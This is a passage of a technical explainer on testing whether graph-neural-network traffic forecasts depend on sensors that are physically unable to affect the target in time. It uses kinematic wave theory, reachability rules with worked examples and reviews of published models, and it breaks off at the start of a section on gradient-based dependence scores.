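# Detecting traffic forecasts that depend on sensors too far away to matter

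## How traffic forecasts are made and what a traffic law rules out

Traffic forecasting means predicting speed or flow on a road network some minutes ahead, using recent measurements from the same network. Road operators use the forecasts to control traffic, and navigation services use them to plan routes. The most popular methods today are neural networks that take readings from every sensor in a region and produce a forecast for each sensor. Such a model can base its forecast for one place on readings from almost anywhere in the region.

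Suppose that at 8:00 such a model forecasts the speed at one freeway sensor for 8:05, and that the forecast depends heavily on the 8:00 reading from a sensor an hour's drive away. No car at the distant sensor at 8:00 will be near the target sensor by 8:05, and no queue there can grow that far in five minutes. The forecast may still be right, because traffic builds up at both places at the same hour every weekday, so the reading at one roughly indicates the reading at the other. But it may be badly wrong on a day when something disrupts traffic at only one of them.

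The hour's drive is an illustration, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a real case in *Reaction-Diffusion Graph Ordinary Differential Equation Networks*. They trained a well-known network on weekday data and ran it on weekend data. For one five-minute forecast, the three most influential sensors were all too far away to reach in that time.

### From loop detector to forecast

Much of the data comes from loop detectors, which are coils of wire under the road whose electrical properties change when a vehicle passes over them. *Measuring Traffic* (2008) reported that inductive loops made up 90 percent of fixed-point sensors, with cameras and radar making up the rest, and supplied 95 percent of the data that transport departments and analysts used. Those figures are old, and GPS and phone traces now supplement the loops. A loop records traffic only where it is installed. *A Graph-based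 Methodology for the Sensorless Estimation of Road Traffic Profiles* (2022) points out that cost keeps operators from equipping every stretch of road, so traffic between detectors has to be inferred.

Readings usually reach the forecaster in five-minute steps, 288 a day for each sensor. Write $x_i(t)$ for the reading at sensor $i$ at time step $t$, and $X_t$ for the list of readings at all $n$ sensors at that step. Rico, Barateiro and Oliveira (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting*, state the task as learning a function $F$ that turns the last $M$ steps into the next $N$. Write $\hat{X}_{t+h}$ for the forecast $h$ steps ahead and $F_h$ for the part of $F$ that produces it. Then

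$$\hat{X}_{t+h} = F_h(X_t, X_{t-1}, \dots, X_{t-M+1};\, G), \qquad h = 1, \dots, N$$

Here $G$ is a graph of how the sensors relate to one another. The history window is the $M$ past steps. The target sensor is the one whose future value is of interest, and the forecast horizon is the time from the latest reading to the moment forecast. Each input reading has a lag, which is its age when the model makes the forecast. With twelve readings at five-minute intervals, the lags run from 0 to 55 minutes.

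For a region with 207 sensors and a window of twelve readings, $F$ has 2,484 input values. Its definition allows any of them to affect the forecast at a given target, so any limit has to come from the graph, the design of the network or training.

### How a graph network passes readings between sensors

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. In traffic forecasting each node is a sensor. Sun and colleagues draw a directed edge between two sensors if a driver can go from one to the other, in the direction of traffic, without passing any other sensor. Yu, Yin and Zhu (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks*, use distance for their Californian data. The weight of the edge between sensors $i$ and $j$, which lie a distance $d_{ij}$ apart, is

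$$w_{ij} = \exp(-d_{ij}^2/\sigma^2) \quad \text{if this is at least } \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With the paper's settings of $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, two stations share an edge only if they are less than about 2.6 distance units apart.

Straight-line distance is an imperfect guide to how far apart two detectors are by road. Detectors on opposite sides of a median may be twenty metres apart, yet a driver may have to go on to the next junction and double back to get from one to the other. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* that closeness on the map does not always match directed road connectivity.

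Graph networks move information along the edges by a procedure called message passing. In each round, every node combines its own values with a summary of its neighbours' values. After $k$ rounds, as Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, explains, a node has taken in information from its whole neighbourhood out to $k$ edges. One round commonly has the form

$$H^{l} = \phi(\tilde{A} H^{l-1} W^{l})$$

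where $H^{l-1}$ holds the current values at all nodes, $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised table of edge weights, $W^{l}$ is a set of weights that training adjusts, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. If the entry of $\tilde{A}$ for two sensors is zero, nothing passes directly between them in that round.

The network in the weekend case was STGCN, the design that Yu and colleagues introduced. It processes a window of twelve readings in two blocks of the same structure. Each block works as follows:

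1. A temporal layer slides along each sensor's own history, three readings at a time, and computes new features from them. A gate, which is a learned multiplier between 0 and 1, controls how much of each feature goes through.
2. A graph layer mixes these features between sensors along the edges.
3. Another temporal layer slides along the mixed features in the same way.

Each temporal layer shortens the sequence by two steps, so twelve steps become eight after the first block and four after the second. An output layer turns the remaining four into a forecast one step ahead, so all twelve readings can contribute to it.

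The design also determines the network's reach in space. In the version of STGCN with a graph kernel of size three, one graph layer covers two edges in each direction, so two blocks cover four. A network that forecasts one five-minute step can forecast 45 minutes ahead by running nine times with its own forecasts as inputs, and each run after the first adds up to four more edges. The reach therefore grows with the horizon, but it is measured in edges, whatever their length. Where edges are long, four of them may span more road than any vehicle covers in five minutes.

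Sensors may also affect each other's forecasts without being connected by the graph's edges. STGCN applies layer normalisation inside each block, which rescales values by their mean and spread. If the code computes that mean over all sensors together, every sensor has some effect on every other. A road-map graph therefore does not prove that a model's forecasts depend only on nearby sensors.

### Graphs that the model learns for itself

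Many newer models replace or supplement the road map with a graph whose edge weights they learn during training. *A Systematic Review of Deep Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives Graph WaveNet as an example. *Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction, in which the model has two tables, $E_1$ and $E_2$, each with one row of adjustable numbers per sensor. The strength of the link between sensors $i$ and $j$ comes from multiplying row $i$ of $E_1$ by row $j$ of $E_2$, entry by entry, and adding up the results. In matrix form this is $E_1 E_2^{\top}$.

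That product doesn't include road distance, direction of travel or travel time. Training adjusts the numbers to lower the forecast error, and if traffic slows at the same time every morning in two places 80 kilometres apart, a strong link between their sensors may lower it. Any sensor can end up linked to any other, so a network of 207 sensors has 42,642 possible directed links, compared with 233 in the road map of one such network in Los Angeles.

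One reason to want this freedom is the criticism, cited by Liu and colleagues, that distance-based graphs are rules of thumb that miss genuine dependencies. Liu and colleagues also find that models with learned graphs are generally more accurate. In their comparison on Los Angeles data, Graph WaveNet has a mean absolute error of 3.06 (in the dataset's speed units) and STGCN 3.39, but the two networks differ in more than their graphs. On the same data, DCRNN, an older network that uses the road map, has an error of 3.14, lower than the 3.58 of STGNCDE, a newer network with a learned graph.

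### The public datasets

Much of this research uses the same few datasets of freeway speeds. The descriptions in the table come from the 2023 paper by Sun and colleagues. The edge counts are for directed road graphs and come from *Incorporating Domain Differential Equations into Graph Convolutional Networks to Lower Generalization Discrepancy* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Area | Period | Sensors | Road edges | Time step |
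|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Los Angeles County | March–June 2012 | 207 | 233 | 5 minutes |
| PEMS-BAY | San Francisco Bay Area | January–May 2017 | 325 | 315 (for 281 sensors) | 5 minutes |
| Seattle-Loop | Greater Seattle | all of 2015 | 323 | 660 | 5 minutes |

The road graph for PEMS-BAY leaves out 44 sensors because their road direction was unclear. Any test of whether traffic conditions at one sensor can reach another needs that direction to tell upstream from downstream. The Los Angeles and Bay Area graphs have little more than one edge per sensor, so they are mostly long chains of detectors along freeways. Only Seattle-Loop covers a full year.

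### What a traffic law rules out

Demand for travel changes with the day and the season, but some constraints on traffic hold whatever the demand. Here, "traffic law" means one of those constraints, not a rule that police enforce.

Traffic at one place affects traffic at another through vehicles that drive there or through a queue that grows back towards it. Both take time, which limits how fast an effect can travel. A car at 100 km/h covers a little over eight kilometres in five minutes.

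Another is the conservation of vehicles. On a stretch of road without ramps, if 150 vehicles enter in five minutes and 120 leave, the stretch holds 30 more than before. With $k$ for density (vehicles per kilometre) and $q$ for flow (vehicles per hour), the continuous version is

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = 0$$

where $x$ is the position along the road. Ramps add terms for the vehicles that join and leave.

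Speed and flow also have bounds. Speed cannot be negative, and in practice average speed does not rise much above the free-flow speed, which is the average speed without congestion. Flow cannot exceed the road's capacity for long. Speed and flow are also linked through density, the number of vehicles per kilometre, because flow equals density times speed. For example, a flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour at 90 km/h means a density of 20 vehicles per kilometre.

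Sun and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a reaction-diffusion equation in which the speed at a sensor changes according to the speeds at its immediate neighbours. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) describes upstream neighbours as acting on the sensor in the direction of travel (diffusion) and downstream neighbours as acting on it against that direction (reaction). The equation is a useful model, but it is not a law in the sense that conservation is, because its coefficients are fitted to data and it does not count vehicles. Its restriction to immediate neighbours is also stricter than physics requires, since a car may pass several detectors in five minutes, so a forecast can break the equation without depending on anything impossible.

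### Accuracy, possibility and dependence

Three questions about a forecast are easy to confuse, and they call for different evidence.

- **Is the forecast accurate?** The answer comes from comparing it with the reading that later arrives.
- **Is the forecast value possible?** This needs the forecast itself and some facts about the road, such as its capacity. Nobody has to wait for the outcome.
- **Does the forecast rest on inputs that could matter?** This needs access to the model, to find which readings moved the forecast, and a road map with travel times, to find which of them could affect the target in time.

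Published comparisons mostly address accuracy. According to *TrafficFlowBench* (2026), an IEEE Big Data Cup competition built on Los Angeles freeway data, most earlier contests reward speed prediction without checking whether the predictions are physically consistent. Its score for traffic states gives 15 percent of the weight to physical consistency, 20 percent to recovering the relation between speed, density and flow on each link, and the rest to accuracy. The score therefore tests whether a forecast is physically possible, but not which inputs it depends on.

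Accuracy is weak evidence of which sensors a forecast depends on, because so much of traffic is routine. In tests by Yu and colleagues on 228 Californian stations, a historical average had a mean absolute error of 4.01. STGCN reduced this to 2.25 for forecasts 15 minutes ahead, but only to 3.57 at 45 minutes, when a rival graph network did no better than the historical average. The tests used only workdays, to exclude atypical traffic. On such days, readings from any sensor that follows the daily pattern roughly indicate the time of day, wherever the sensor is.

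A made-up example shows how a model can be accurate, give possible values and still depend on the wrong input. Sensors A and B are 100 kilometres apart, and both slow down in the morning peak. At 7:25, two rules forecast the speed at A for 7:30. The "remote rule" takes the latest speed at A and adds the latest five-minute change at B. The "local rule" adds the latest five-minute change at A instead. All speeds are in km/h.

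| Morning | A at 7:20, 7:25 | B at 7:20, 7:25 | Remote rule | Local rule | A at 7:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90, 84 | 92, 86 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Crash near B | 90, 84 | 92, 30 | 22 | 78 | 78 |

On ordinary mornings, both rules correctly forecast 78 km/h, which is well within the bounds, so tests of accuracy or possibility cannot distinguish them. But the remote rule takes its entire adjustment from a place that cannot affect A by 7:30. The two sensors' readings move together only because both depend on the hour of the day. When a crash blocks the road near B, the remote rule forecasts 22 km/h for A, which is wrong by 56 km/h. A check on the value alone would not catch this error, because 22 km/h is a possible freeway speed.

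A forecast can still be wrong when it uses readings from the right place. If A slows from 10 to 4 km/h in a jam, the local rule forecasts an impossible speed of −2 km/h, even though its readings come from the target itself.

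## Calculating which sensors can affect the target in time

How far an effect can travel by the forecast time depends on its direction along the road. Effects that move with the traffic go at most about as fast as the cars, while those that move against it, as a growing queue does, are several times slower. The theory behind both limits dates from the 1950s.

### Kinematic waves

Lighthill and Whitham (1955), in *On kinematic waves*, treated traffic on a long, crowded road as a continuous flow, by analogy with floods moving down rivers. Richards (1956), in *Shock Waves on the Highway*, independently arrived at the same model. It combines conservation of vehicles with the assumption that the flow $q$ at any point on a given road depends only on the density $k$. Flow is zero when the road is empty or cars stand bumper to bumper, and it reaches its maximum, the road's capacity, at a density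 in between.

To find the speed of a disturbance, Lighthill and Whitham imagined two cyclists on a track beside the road. Both ride at the same constant speed $U$, one some time behind the other. Per hour, the vehicles that overtake a cyclist outnumber those the cyclist overtakes by $q - kU$. Now suppose that the traffic changes from flow $q_1$ and density $k_1$ to flow $q_2$ and density $k_2$, and that the cyclists choose the speed at which this count is the same for both of them. Then $q_1 - k_1U = q_2 - k_2U$, which gives

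$$U = \frac{q_2 - q_1}{k_2 - k_1}$$

At that speed the number of vehicles between the cyclists stays constant, and the change in flow travels along with them. For a small change, the formula becomes the slope of the curve of flow against density, $c = dq/dk$. Since flow equals density times average speed $v$,

$$c = v + k\,\frac{dv}{dk}$$

Drivers slow down as a road fills up, so $dv/dk$ is negative, or zero when the road is nearly empty. The wave speed $c$ therefore never exceeds the average car speed $v$. Since $v$ never exceeds the free-flow speed, a disturbance cannot move downstream faster than the free-flow speed either.

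Drivers respond to what is in front of them, such as a brake light or a gap, so a disturbance passes back from car to car while the line rolls forward. In light traffic, the line moves forward faster than the disturbance passes back through it, so the disturbance still travels downstream. Above the density of maximum flow, $dq/dk$ is negative and the disturbance travels upstream.

The formula for $U$ also gives the speed at which a queue grows. In a made-up example, 1,800 vehicles an hour arrive in a lane at a density of 20 per kilometre and join a queue that flows at 1,200 vehicles an hour with a density of 60 per kilometre. The back of the queue moves at $(1200 - 1800)/(60 - 20) = -15$ km/h, or 15 km/h upstream. If the curve of flow against density bends downwards throughout, as in the usual models, the back of a queue never moves upstream faster than a small disturbance inside the queue,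 so one wave speed can serve as the limit for both.

### How fast congestion moves upstream

The theory sets only the downstream limit, and the upstream limit depends on the shape of the curve at high density. In 1935 Greenshields drew a straight line, falling from the free-flow speed to zero, through measurements of speed against density. If that line held all the way to a standstill, disturbances in a jam would move upstream at the free-flow speed, which nobody observes. Lighthill and Whitham noted that the line had no data points over a large middle range and that the true curve probably ran below it.

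Data on the gaps between cars give a much better estimate. According to Lighthill and Whitham, the fronts of successive British cars were about 17 feet apart at a standstill, and the distance grew by about 1.2 feet for each extra mile per hour. If spacing is $s = 17 + 1.2v$, then flow is $v/s$ and density is $1/s$, so the congested part of the flow-density curve is a straight line with slope $-17/1.2$. This means that waves in congested traffic move upstream at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The paper doesn't do this calculation, but the result is close to later measurements.

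The survey *Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their Implications for Traffic Modeling* reports that stop-and-go waves travel against the traffic at 15 ± 5 km/h. It also cites findings that ramps and intersections do not change the speed of wide jams, so a single speed is reasonable for a freeway with many junctions.

The most detailed measurements come from a stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee where cameras track individual vehicles. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) analyses six days of these tracks from late 2022. It defines a wave as a connected region of road and time in which vehicles drive below a chosen speed, and measures how fast the wave's front (where vehicles slow down) and tail (where they speed up again) move upstream. Among fronts and tails that travelled at least half a mile, the fronts averaged between 10.3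 and 13.7 mph (16.5 to 22 km/h), depending on the lane and the chosen speed. The tails were mostly slower, so the waves widened as they travelled.

These speeds are all averages, so some waves must have been faster. A calculation meant to show that an effect could not have arrived in time must use a speed near the top of the range. The worked example below uses 18 km/h, which is near the middle, and its result is sensitive to this choice.

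### Daganzo's critique

Traffic theorists have used this kind of limit before to criticize models. Starting in the early 1970s, some extended the Lighthill–Whitham–Richards model, which cannot explain why heavy traffic breaks up into stop-and-go waves. They added a second equation for how average speed changes over time, with a term that resembles pressure in a gas. Daganzo (1995), in *Requiem for second-order fluid approximations of traffic flow*, argued that this made the model worse. Under certain conditions, the extended models predict negative speeds, which means cars driving backwards.

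Daganzo's other objection, which Helbing and Johansson (2008) set out in detail in *On the Controversy around Daganzo’s Requiem for and Aw-Rascle’s Resurrection*, was about cause and effect. Every such model has characteristic speeds, which determine where and when conditions at one place affect the solution elsewhere. In the models that Daganzo criticised, one characteristic speed is always higher than the speed of the traffic, so what happens to a group of cars depends partly on the traffic behind it. Drivers respond mostly to what is ahead, unlike gas molecules, which respond to collisions from behind.

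Daganzo could make this point without comparing any forecast with data, because the equations determine where an effect can come from. *Some Remarks* (Rascle, 2007) describes the negative speeds and the overly fast wave as two paradoxes. Aw and Rascle had published a repaired model in 2000, in which one characteristic speed equals the speed of the traffic and the other is lower.

Helbing and Johansson doubted that the repair was necessary. They showed that the fast wave also appears in a model of individual cars in which each driver reacts only to the car in front. In their simulation, ten cars in a line start at different speeds, and the last is furthest from the speed its driver wants. It therefore adjusts first, and the adjustment seems to move forward through the line faster than any car. The pattern disappears within about one second, the time they set for drivers to adjust their speed.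 *Comment on “On the controversy around Daganzo's requiem for and Aw-Rascle's resurrection”* (2009) replied that the fast waves produce counterintuitive predictions, and that anyone who keeps them in a model has to justify them by the physics of traffic and by observation.

The simulation shows that a slowdown can appear at one sensor and then at another as if it had traveled very fast, even though neither place affected the other. Limits on how fast an effect can travel therefore have to come from how vehicles and queues move, not from how fast a pattern appears to move across sensors.

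### The reachability rule

Let $d$ be the road distance between a sensor and the target, $\ell$ the lag of the reading and $h$ the forecast horizon, now in minutes. An effect that was present when the reading was taken has $\ell + h$ minutes to get to the target. With $v_f$ for the free-flow speed and $w$ for the speed of congestion waves, a reading is reachable if

$$d \le v_f\,(\ell + h) \quad \text{(sensor upstream of the target)}$$

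$$d \le w\,(\ell + h) \quad \text{(sensor downstream of the target)}$$

The rule should include lag because the model receives old readings along with new ones. By 8:00, the vehicles recorded in a 7:05 reading have been driving for another 55 minutes. A rule that compared distance with the horizon alone would treat all twelve readings from a sensor alike, and would wrongly classify many of them as unable to affect the target in time.

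When readings are averaged over five-minute intervals, a car can have more time to reach the target than the lag plus the horizon. Suppose that the reading stamped 8:00 is an average over 7:55 to 8:00, and the forecast for 8:05 is of the average over 8:00 to 8:05. A car that passes the distant sensor just after 7:55 and the target just before 8:05 contributes to both averages. It has had almost ten minutes to make the trip, although the lag $\ell$ is zero and the horizon $h$ is five minutes. In general, the longest time available is $\ell + h + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the length of an interval. This limit is generous, since a car that reaches the target in the last second hardly changes the average.

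With a free-flow speed of 105 km/h, a wave speed of 18 km/h and the five-minute correction, the rule gives these maximum distances:

| Horizon | Lag | Time available | Upstream limit | Downstream limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 0 min | 10 min | 17.5 km | 3.0 km |
| 5 min | 55 min | 65 min | 113.8 km | 19.5 km |
| 60 min | 0 min | 65 min | 113.8 km | 19.5 km |
| 60 min | 55 min | 120 min | 210.0 km | 36.0 km |

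For an hour-ahead forecast, the upstream limit is so large that it excludes few sensors in most regional networks. The rule is most restrictive for short horizons, recent readings and downstream sensors.

A reading that passes the rule may still have no effect on the target, because the rule assumes the fastest travel in either direction regardless of that day's traffic. When traffic flows freely between the target and a downstream sensor, no disturbance moves upstream, and even a queue at that sensor may clear long before it reaches the target.

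### A sensor 20 kilometres away

The following calculation uses assumed speeds, not data. The horizon is 5 minutes, and the model receives twelve readings with lags from 0 to 55 minutes. The free-flow speed is 105 km/h, the wave speed is 18 km/h, and the sensor is 20 km from the target by road.

If the sensor is upstream, an effect takes $20/105$ of an hour, or 11.4 minutes, to reach the target. The latest reading has 10 minutes available, including the correction, so it is unreachable and the rule excludes it. The other eleven readings are reachable, since the next one, with a lag of 5 minutes, has 15 minutes available and the older ones have more.

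If the sensor is downstream, an effect takes $20/18$ of an hour, or 66.7 minutes, to reach the target. Even the oldest reading allows only $55 + 5 + 5 = 65$ minutes, so the rule excludes all twelve readings.

At the same distance from the target, a sensor is thus almost fully admissible on one side and completely inadmissible on the other. A map of which sensors a model depends on can't show whether the dependence is physically possible unless it also includes directions and lags.

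### Sensors on another branch

Many pairs of sensors in a freeway network are neither upstream nor downstream of each other. Suppose a freeway forks, with the target 5 kilometres along the left branch and another sensor 10 kilometres along the right branch. A queue at that sensor can grow back to the fork and hold up traffic bound for the left branch, which then changes the flow at the target. The effect travels the first 10 kilometres at wave speed and the last 5 at free-flow speed. At the speeds used above, that takes $33.3 + 2.9 = 36.2$ minutes, so for a five-minute forecast the rule admits readings with a lag of 30 minutes or more.

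The two formulas are special cases of a shortest-path calculation. Each stretch of road of length $d$ becomes two links, one in the direction of traffic that takes $d/v_f$ and one against it that takes $d/w$. Standard algorithms then find the shortest time $\tau_{ij}$ from sensor $i$ to target $j$ over all combinations of such links, and the reading is reachable if

$$\tau_{ij} \le \ell + h + \Delta$$

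This version also covers merging roads, where traffic from one branch travels down to the junction and causes a queue that grows back up the other. Each stretch can have its own speeds, which matters when a network includes ramps or city streets.

### The free-flow reachable matrix

Cui, Henrickson and colleagues (2018), in *Traffic Graph Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, built a travel-time limit into a forecasting model. They objected that earlier graph networks did not confine themselves to the real structure of the road network, although places far apart should not influence each other within a short time. Their free-flow reachable matrix has one entry for every pair of sensors:

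$$\mathcal{FFR}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S^{\mathcal{FF}}_{ij}\, m\,\Delta t - Dist_{ij} \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S^{\mathcal{FF}}_{ij}$ is the free-flow speed between the two sensors, $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step, $m$ is the number of steps allowed and $Dist_{ij}$ is the distance by road. The network multiplies its learned graph weights by this matrix, entry by entry, so a zero removes the link. A second matrix removes links between sensors that are more than a set number of edges apart.

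Cui and colleagues make the graph undirected because slowdowns spread upstream and groups of vehicles carry their characteristics downstream. But their matrix uses the free-flow speed of 105 km/h in both directions, while slowdowns spread upstream at only 18 km/h. This makes the distance limit for sensors downstream of the target almost six times too long.

The matrix also applies the same distance limit to every lag. For the Seattle freeways, Cui and colleagues took the speed limit of 60 mph as the free-flow speed and allowed three five-minute steps, which gives a limit of 15 miles, or 24 kilometres. The model receives ten readings and forecasts the next one. At 60 mph, the rule above would allow 16 kilometres upstream for the latest reading and 89 for the oldest. Downstream, with waves at 18 km/h, it would allow 3 and 16.5 kilometres. The matrix is therefore too permissive for every reading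 from downstream and for the latest reading from upstream. For older readings from upstream, it is stricter than physics requires. This is acceptable in a forecasting model, which may leave out possible influences, but a test that used the matrix to count impossible influences would wrongly include some possible ones.

Distant sensors can also affect the target's forecast through the model's LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. The LSTM receives the features after the graph step. Its gates control what the memory keeps, and each gate multiplies the features of *all* sensors by a full table of learned weights, to which the matrix does not apply. Whether distant sensors have a noticeable effect depends on what the model learned, and only a measurement on the trained model can show that.

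Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Geographic and Long-term Temporal Graph for Traffic Forecasting*, used the same matrix for a different purpose. They linked each road to the roads with the most similar average speeds over the day, for example two distant roads near office buildings, and then used the matrix to remove links that were too long. For a model that forecasts five minutes ahead, they suggest a large time unit, such as 20 minutes. A single 20-minute unit allows links of up to 32 kilometres at 60 mph. The links that remain may still reflect a shared daily routine rather than an effect of one road on the other.

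### Weights based on travel time

The free-flow reachable matrix gives a yes or no for each pair of sensors. *Incorporating Reachability Knowledge into a Multi-Spatial Graph Convolution Based Seq2Seq Model* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each combination of sensor pair, input step and forecast step. If the average travel time from sensor $i$ to target $j$ is $M_{ij}$ minutes, vehicles that leave $i$ during one five-minute interval arrive at $j$ during a five-minute interval that starts $M_{ij}$ minutes later. The weight is the share of this arrival interval that falls within the interval being forecast.

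Ye and colleagues write this as a list of cases. For two different sensors, and in the notation used here, the cases amount to

$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|M_{ij} - (\ell + h)|}{\Delta}\right)$$

The weight is 1 when the travel time $M_{ij}$ equals lag plus horizon, $\ell + h$, and falls to 0 when they differ by a full interval, $\Delta$. It is therefore zero once $M_{ij}$ reaches $\ell + h + \Delta$, the limit in the reachability rule, including the correction for five-minute averages. A sensor's weight for its own future is always 1.

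For the sensor 20 kilometres upstream, $M_{ij}$ is 11.4 minutes in free-flowing traffic. The latest reading gets a weight of 0. The readings with lags of 5 and 10 minutes get 0.71 and 0.29, and all older ones get 0 because the vehicles they describe have already passed the target. The weights exclude ten readings, compared with one under the rule.

The weights are a reasonable guide to which readings are likely to be useful, but using them to test what is impossible would wrongly flag legitimate dependence. If congestion stretches the drive to 30 minutes, the relevant readings are ones that the free-flow calculation sets to zero. Vehicles can also leave a queue behind them, so they may still affect the target after they have passed. The formula also has no term for a queue that grows upstream, because $M_{ij}$ describes vehicles driving from $i$ to $j$. A test for impossible dependence should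 therefore use only the upper limit.

Ye and colleagues also combine the weights with a second set of links, which the model recalculates from current traffic. These links can connect any two sensors, however far apart, so the weights don't restrict the model as a whole.

### Choices that change the answer

The next table shows the 20-kilometre calculation under other assumptions. The horizon is still five minutes and the one-interval correction applies unless otherwise noted in the table.

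| Sensor | Assumption | Time needed | Readings ruled out, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 105 km/h | 11.4 min | 1 |
| Upstream | 105 km/h, no correction for averaging | 11.4 min | 2 |
| Upstream | 120 km/h | 10.0 min | 0 |
| Downstream | 15 km/h | 80.0 min | 12 |
| Downstream | 18 km/h | 66.7 min | 12 |
| Downstream | 22 km/h | 54.5 min | 9 |
| Downstream | 25 km/h | 48.0 min | 8 |
| Downstream | free-flow speed of 105 km/h, as in an undirected graph | 11.4 min | 1 |

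If the wave speed exceeds about 18.5 km/h, the oldest downstream reading can affect the target in time. Many of the averages that Ji and colleagues measured are higher than that, so the conclusion that every reading is ruled out is fragile at this distance. Excluding the more recent readings is robust, because even at 25 km/h the rule excludes every reading less than 40 minutes old.

Free-flow speed needs similar care because it is an average, and some drivers exceed it. The average also depends on how it is measured. Lighthill and Whitham distinguish the average over vehicles passing a point from the average over vehicles on a stretch of road, and the first is higher because fast vehicles pass a fixed point more often. For a test of impossibility, a high percentile of measured speeds, such as the 95th, is safer than a mean or the speed limit, although the test then misses some dependence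 that is impossible. In the example, 120 km/h is fast enough for every upstream reading to affect the target in time.

Distance should be measured along the road, for the reasons given earlier about detectors on opposite sides of a median. Straight-line distance is suitable only as a quick first check where a full road map is missing. No road is shorter than the straight line, so a reading that is out of reach in a straight line at the highest plausible speed is out of reach by any route. However, the 20-kilometre sensor might be only 15 kilometres away in a straight line, and then even the latest upstream reading would pass the check at 105 km/h.

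Whether a sensor is upstream or downstream of the target makes the largest difference, but this is sometimes unknown, as with the 44 sensors left out of the Bay Area road graph. The cautious approach is to calculate both possibilities and count a reading as unreachable only if it fails under both, which in practice gives these sensors the free-flow limit. A wrong direction label is worse than a missing one, because if an upstream sensor is labeled downstream, the rule will exclude readings whose effects can easily arrive in time.

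The rule depends on the fastest path by any road, but a sensor graph contains only the roads with detectors. If an unmonitored road connects the same two points over 16 kilometres and drivers average 100 km/h on it, the trip takes 9.6 minutes. The upstream sensor's latest reading can then affect the target in time after all. Travel times should therefore come from a complete road map wherever one is available.

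### Channels faster than vehicles

In the kinematic theory, drivers respond to the cars ahead of them. A driver with a navigation app can also respond to a crash 50 kilometres away and leave the freeway long before any queue arrives. Roadside message signs let every passing driver do the same. Coordinated traffic signals and freeway ramp signals can change their timing at many places in response to one detector. Ji and colleagues expect the Interstate 24 test site to host experiments with variable speed limits and lane control, which would slow traffic in places the congestion has not reached. Sun, Wang and colleagues note that forecasts feed into map apps, ride-hailing apps and the control of urban congestion, so forecasts can also carry the effects of distant traffic.

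None of this moves vehicles from the distant place to the target. It works through drivers who are already near the target, and the delay has parts that one can estimate separately:

$$\tau_{\text{info}} = t_{\text{publish}} + t_{\text{respond}} + \tau_{rj}$$

The first part is the time until the system detects the event and publishes a message or changes a signal. The second is the time drivers take to respond, and $\tau_{rj}$ is the travel time to the target $j$ from the place $r$ where they respond.

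In another example with made-up numbers, a crash happens 50 kilometres downstream of the target. Three minutes after speeds fall there, a sign 4 kilometres upstream of the target advises drivers to take the next exit, and some do so immediately. Traffic at the target thins out 2.3 minutes later, for a total delay of 5.3 minutes. The latest reading from the crash site is taken 10 minutes before the time being forecast, so the slowdown it records can affect the target through the sign in time. A queue would need 167 minutes to cover the 50 kilometres.

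Signs and signals are easy to add to the shortest-path calculation because the operator knows where they are and which detectors control them. Each becomes an extra link with its own delay. If the operator logs messages and signal changes, the extra links can apply only when the system was active.

Navigation apps are harder to handle because they could in principle connect any two places, and linking every pair of sensors would leave the rule almost nothing to exclude. A practical compromise is to calculate reachability twice, once for vehicles and queues alone and once with information links between places that share drivers. If a crash happens on a road that nobody passing the target planned to use, those drivers have no reason to change their route. A sensor on that road therefore stays excluded in both calculations, unless the crash diverts other drivers onto the target's road. Anyone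 who reports a dependence as impossible can then state which of the two calculations excludes it.

Changes in flow and speed at the target also help distinguish these channels from a model's mistake. When drivers avoid a crash far ahead, fewer vehicles pass the target, and speeds there stay the same or rise. When they divert from a parallel freeway onto the target's road, flow rises and speed may fall, but only by as much as the extra traffic slows it. The made-up remote rule differs from both cases because it applied the whole speed drop at a distant crash site to the target.

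## Measuring which sensors a forecast depends on

The reachability rule either allows or excludes each combination of sensor and lag. To find out whether a trained model uses the excluded readings, an analyst needs a dependence score for each combination, which measures how much that reading contributes to a given forecast. Several methods produce such scores, but in an example below, their results for the same forecast differ by a factor of thirty. Some methods score only sensors or links, not individual lags, which is too coarse for the rule.

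### What the architecture allows

Counting layers costs almost nothing and settles some cases. STGCN's graph layer is a Chebyshev graph convolution, which collects information from up to $K-1$ edges away, as *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) explains. Here $K$ is the size of the layer's kernel. A network with $L$ such layers therefore has a reach of

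$$R = L\,(K-1) \text{ edges}$$

for each run of the model. If a sensor is more than $R$ edges from the target, its dependence score is exactly zero, provided that information has no other route between sensors. Normalisation over all sensors would be such a route. An analyst can check by making a large change to a reading outside the bound and running the model again. The forecast should stay the same to the last digit.

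The temporal layers similarly limit how far back the readings that affect a forecast can go. In STGCN, all twelve readings can affect the forecast only because the output layer uses all four time steps that remain after the second block. If it used only the last step, the forecast could depend only on the latest nine readings.

Bahi notes that a road graph with a distance cut-off builds in an assumption about how far influence extends. A learned graph has no such limit, because it can connect any two sensors directly.

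Even for readings within the bound, dependence has to be measured, because a path through the network does not show that the model makes good use of it. *How Much Graph Is Too Much?* (2026) compares graph networks with a recurrent network that has no graph, on traffic speed, electricity demand and unemployment. With the same graph, errors can be higher or lower than those of the graph-free network, depending on where the neighbours' information enters the model.

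### Gradients and integrated gradients

Write $x_{i\ell}$ for the reading at sensor $i$ with lag $\ell$, and $F(x)$ for the forecast at the target given all the readings $x$. The gradient score is the slope

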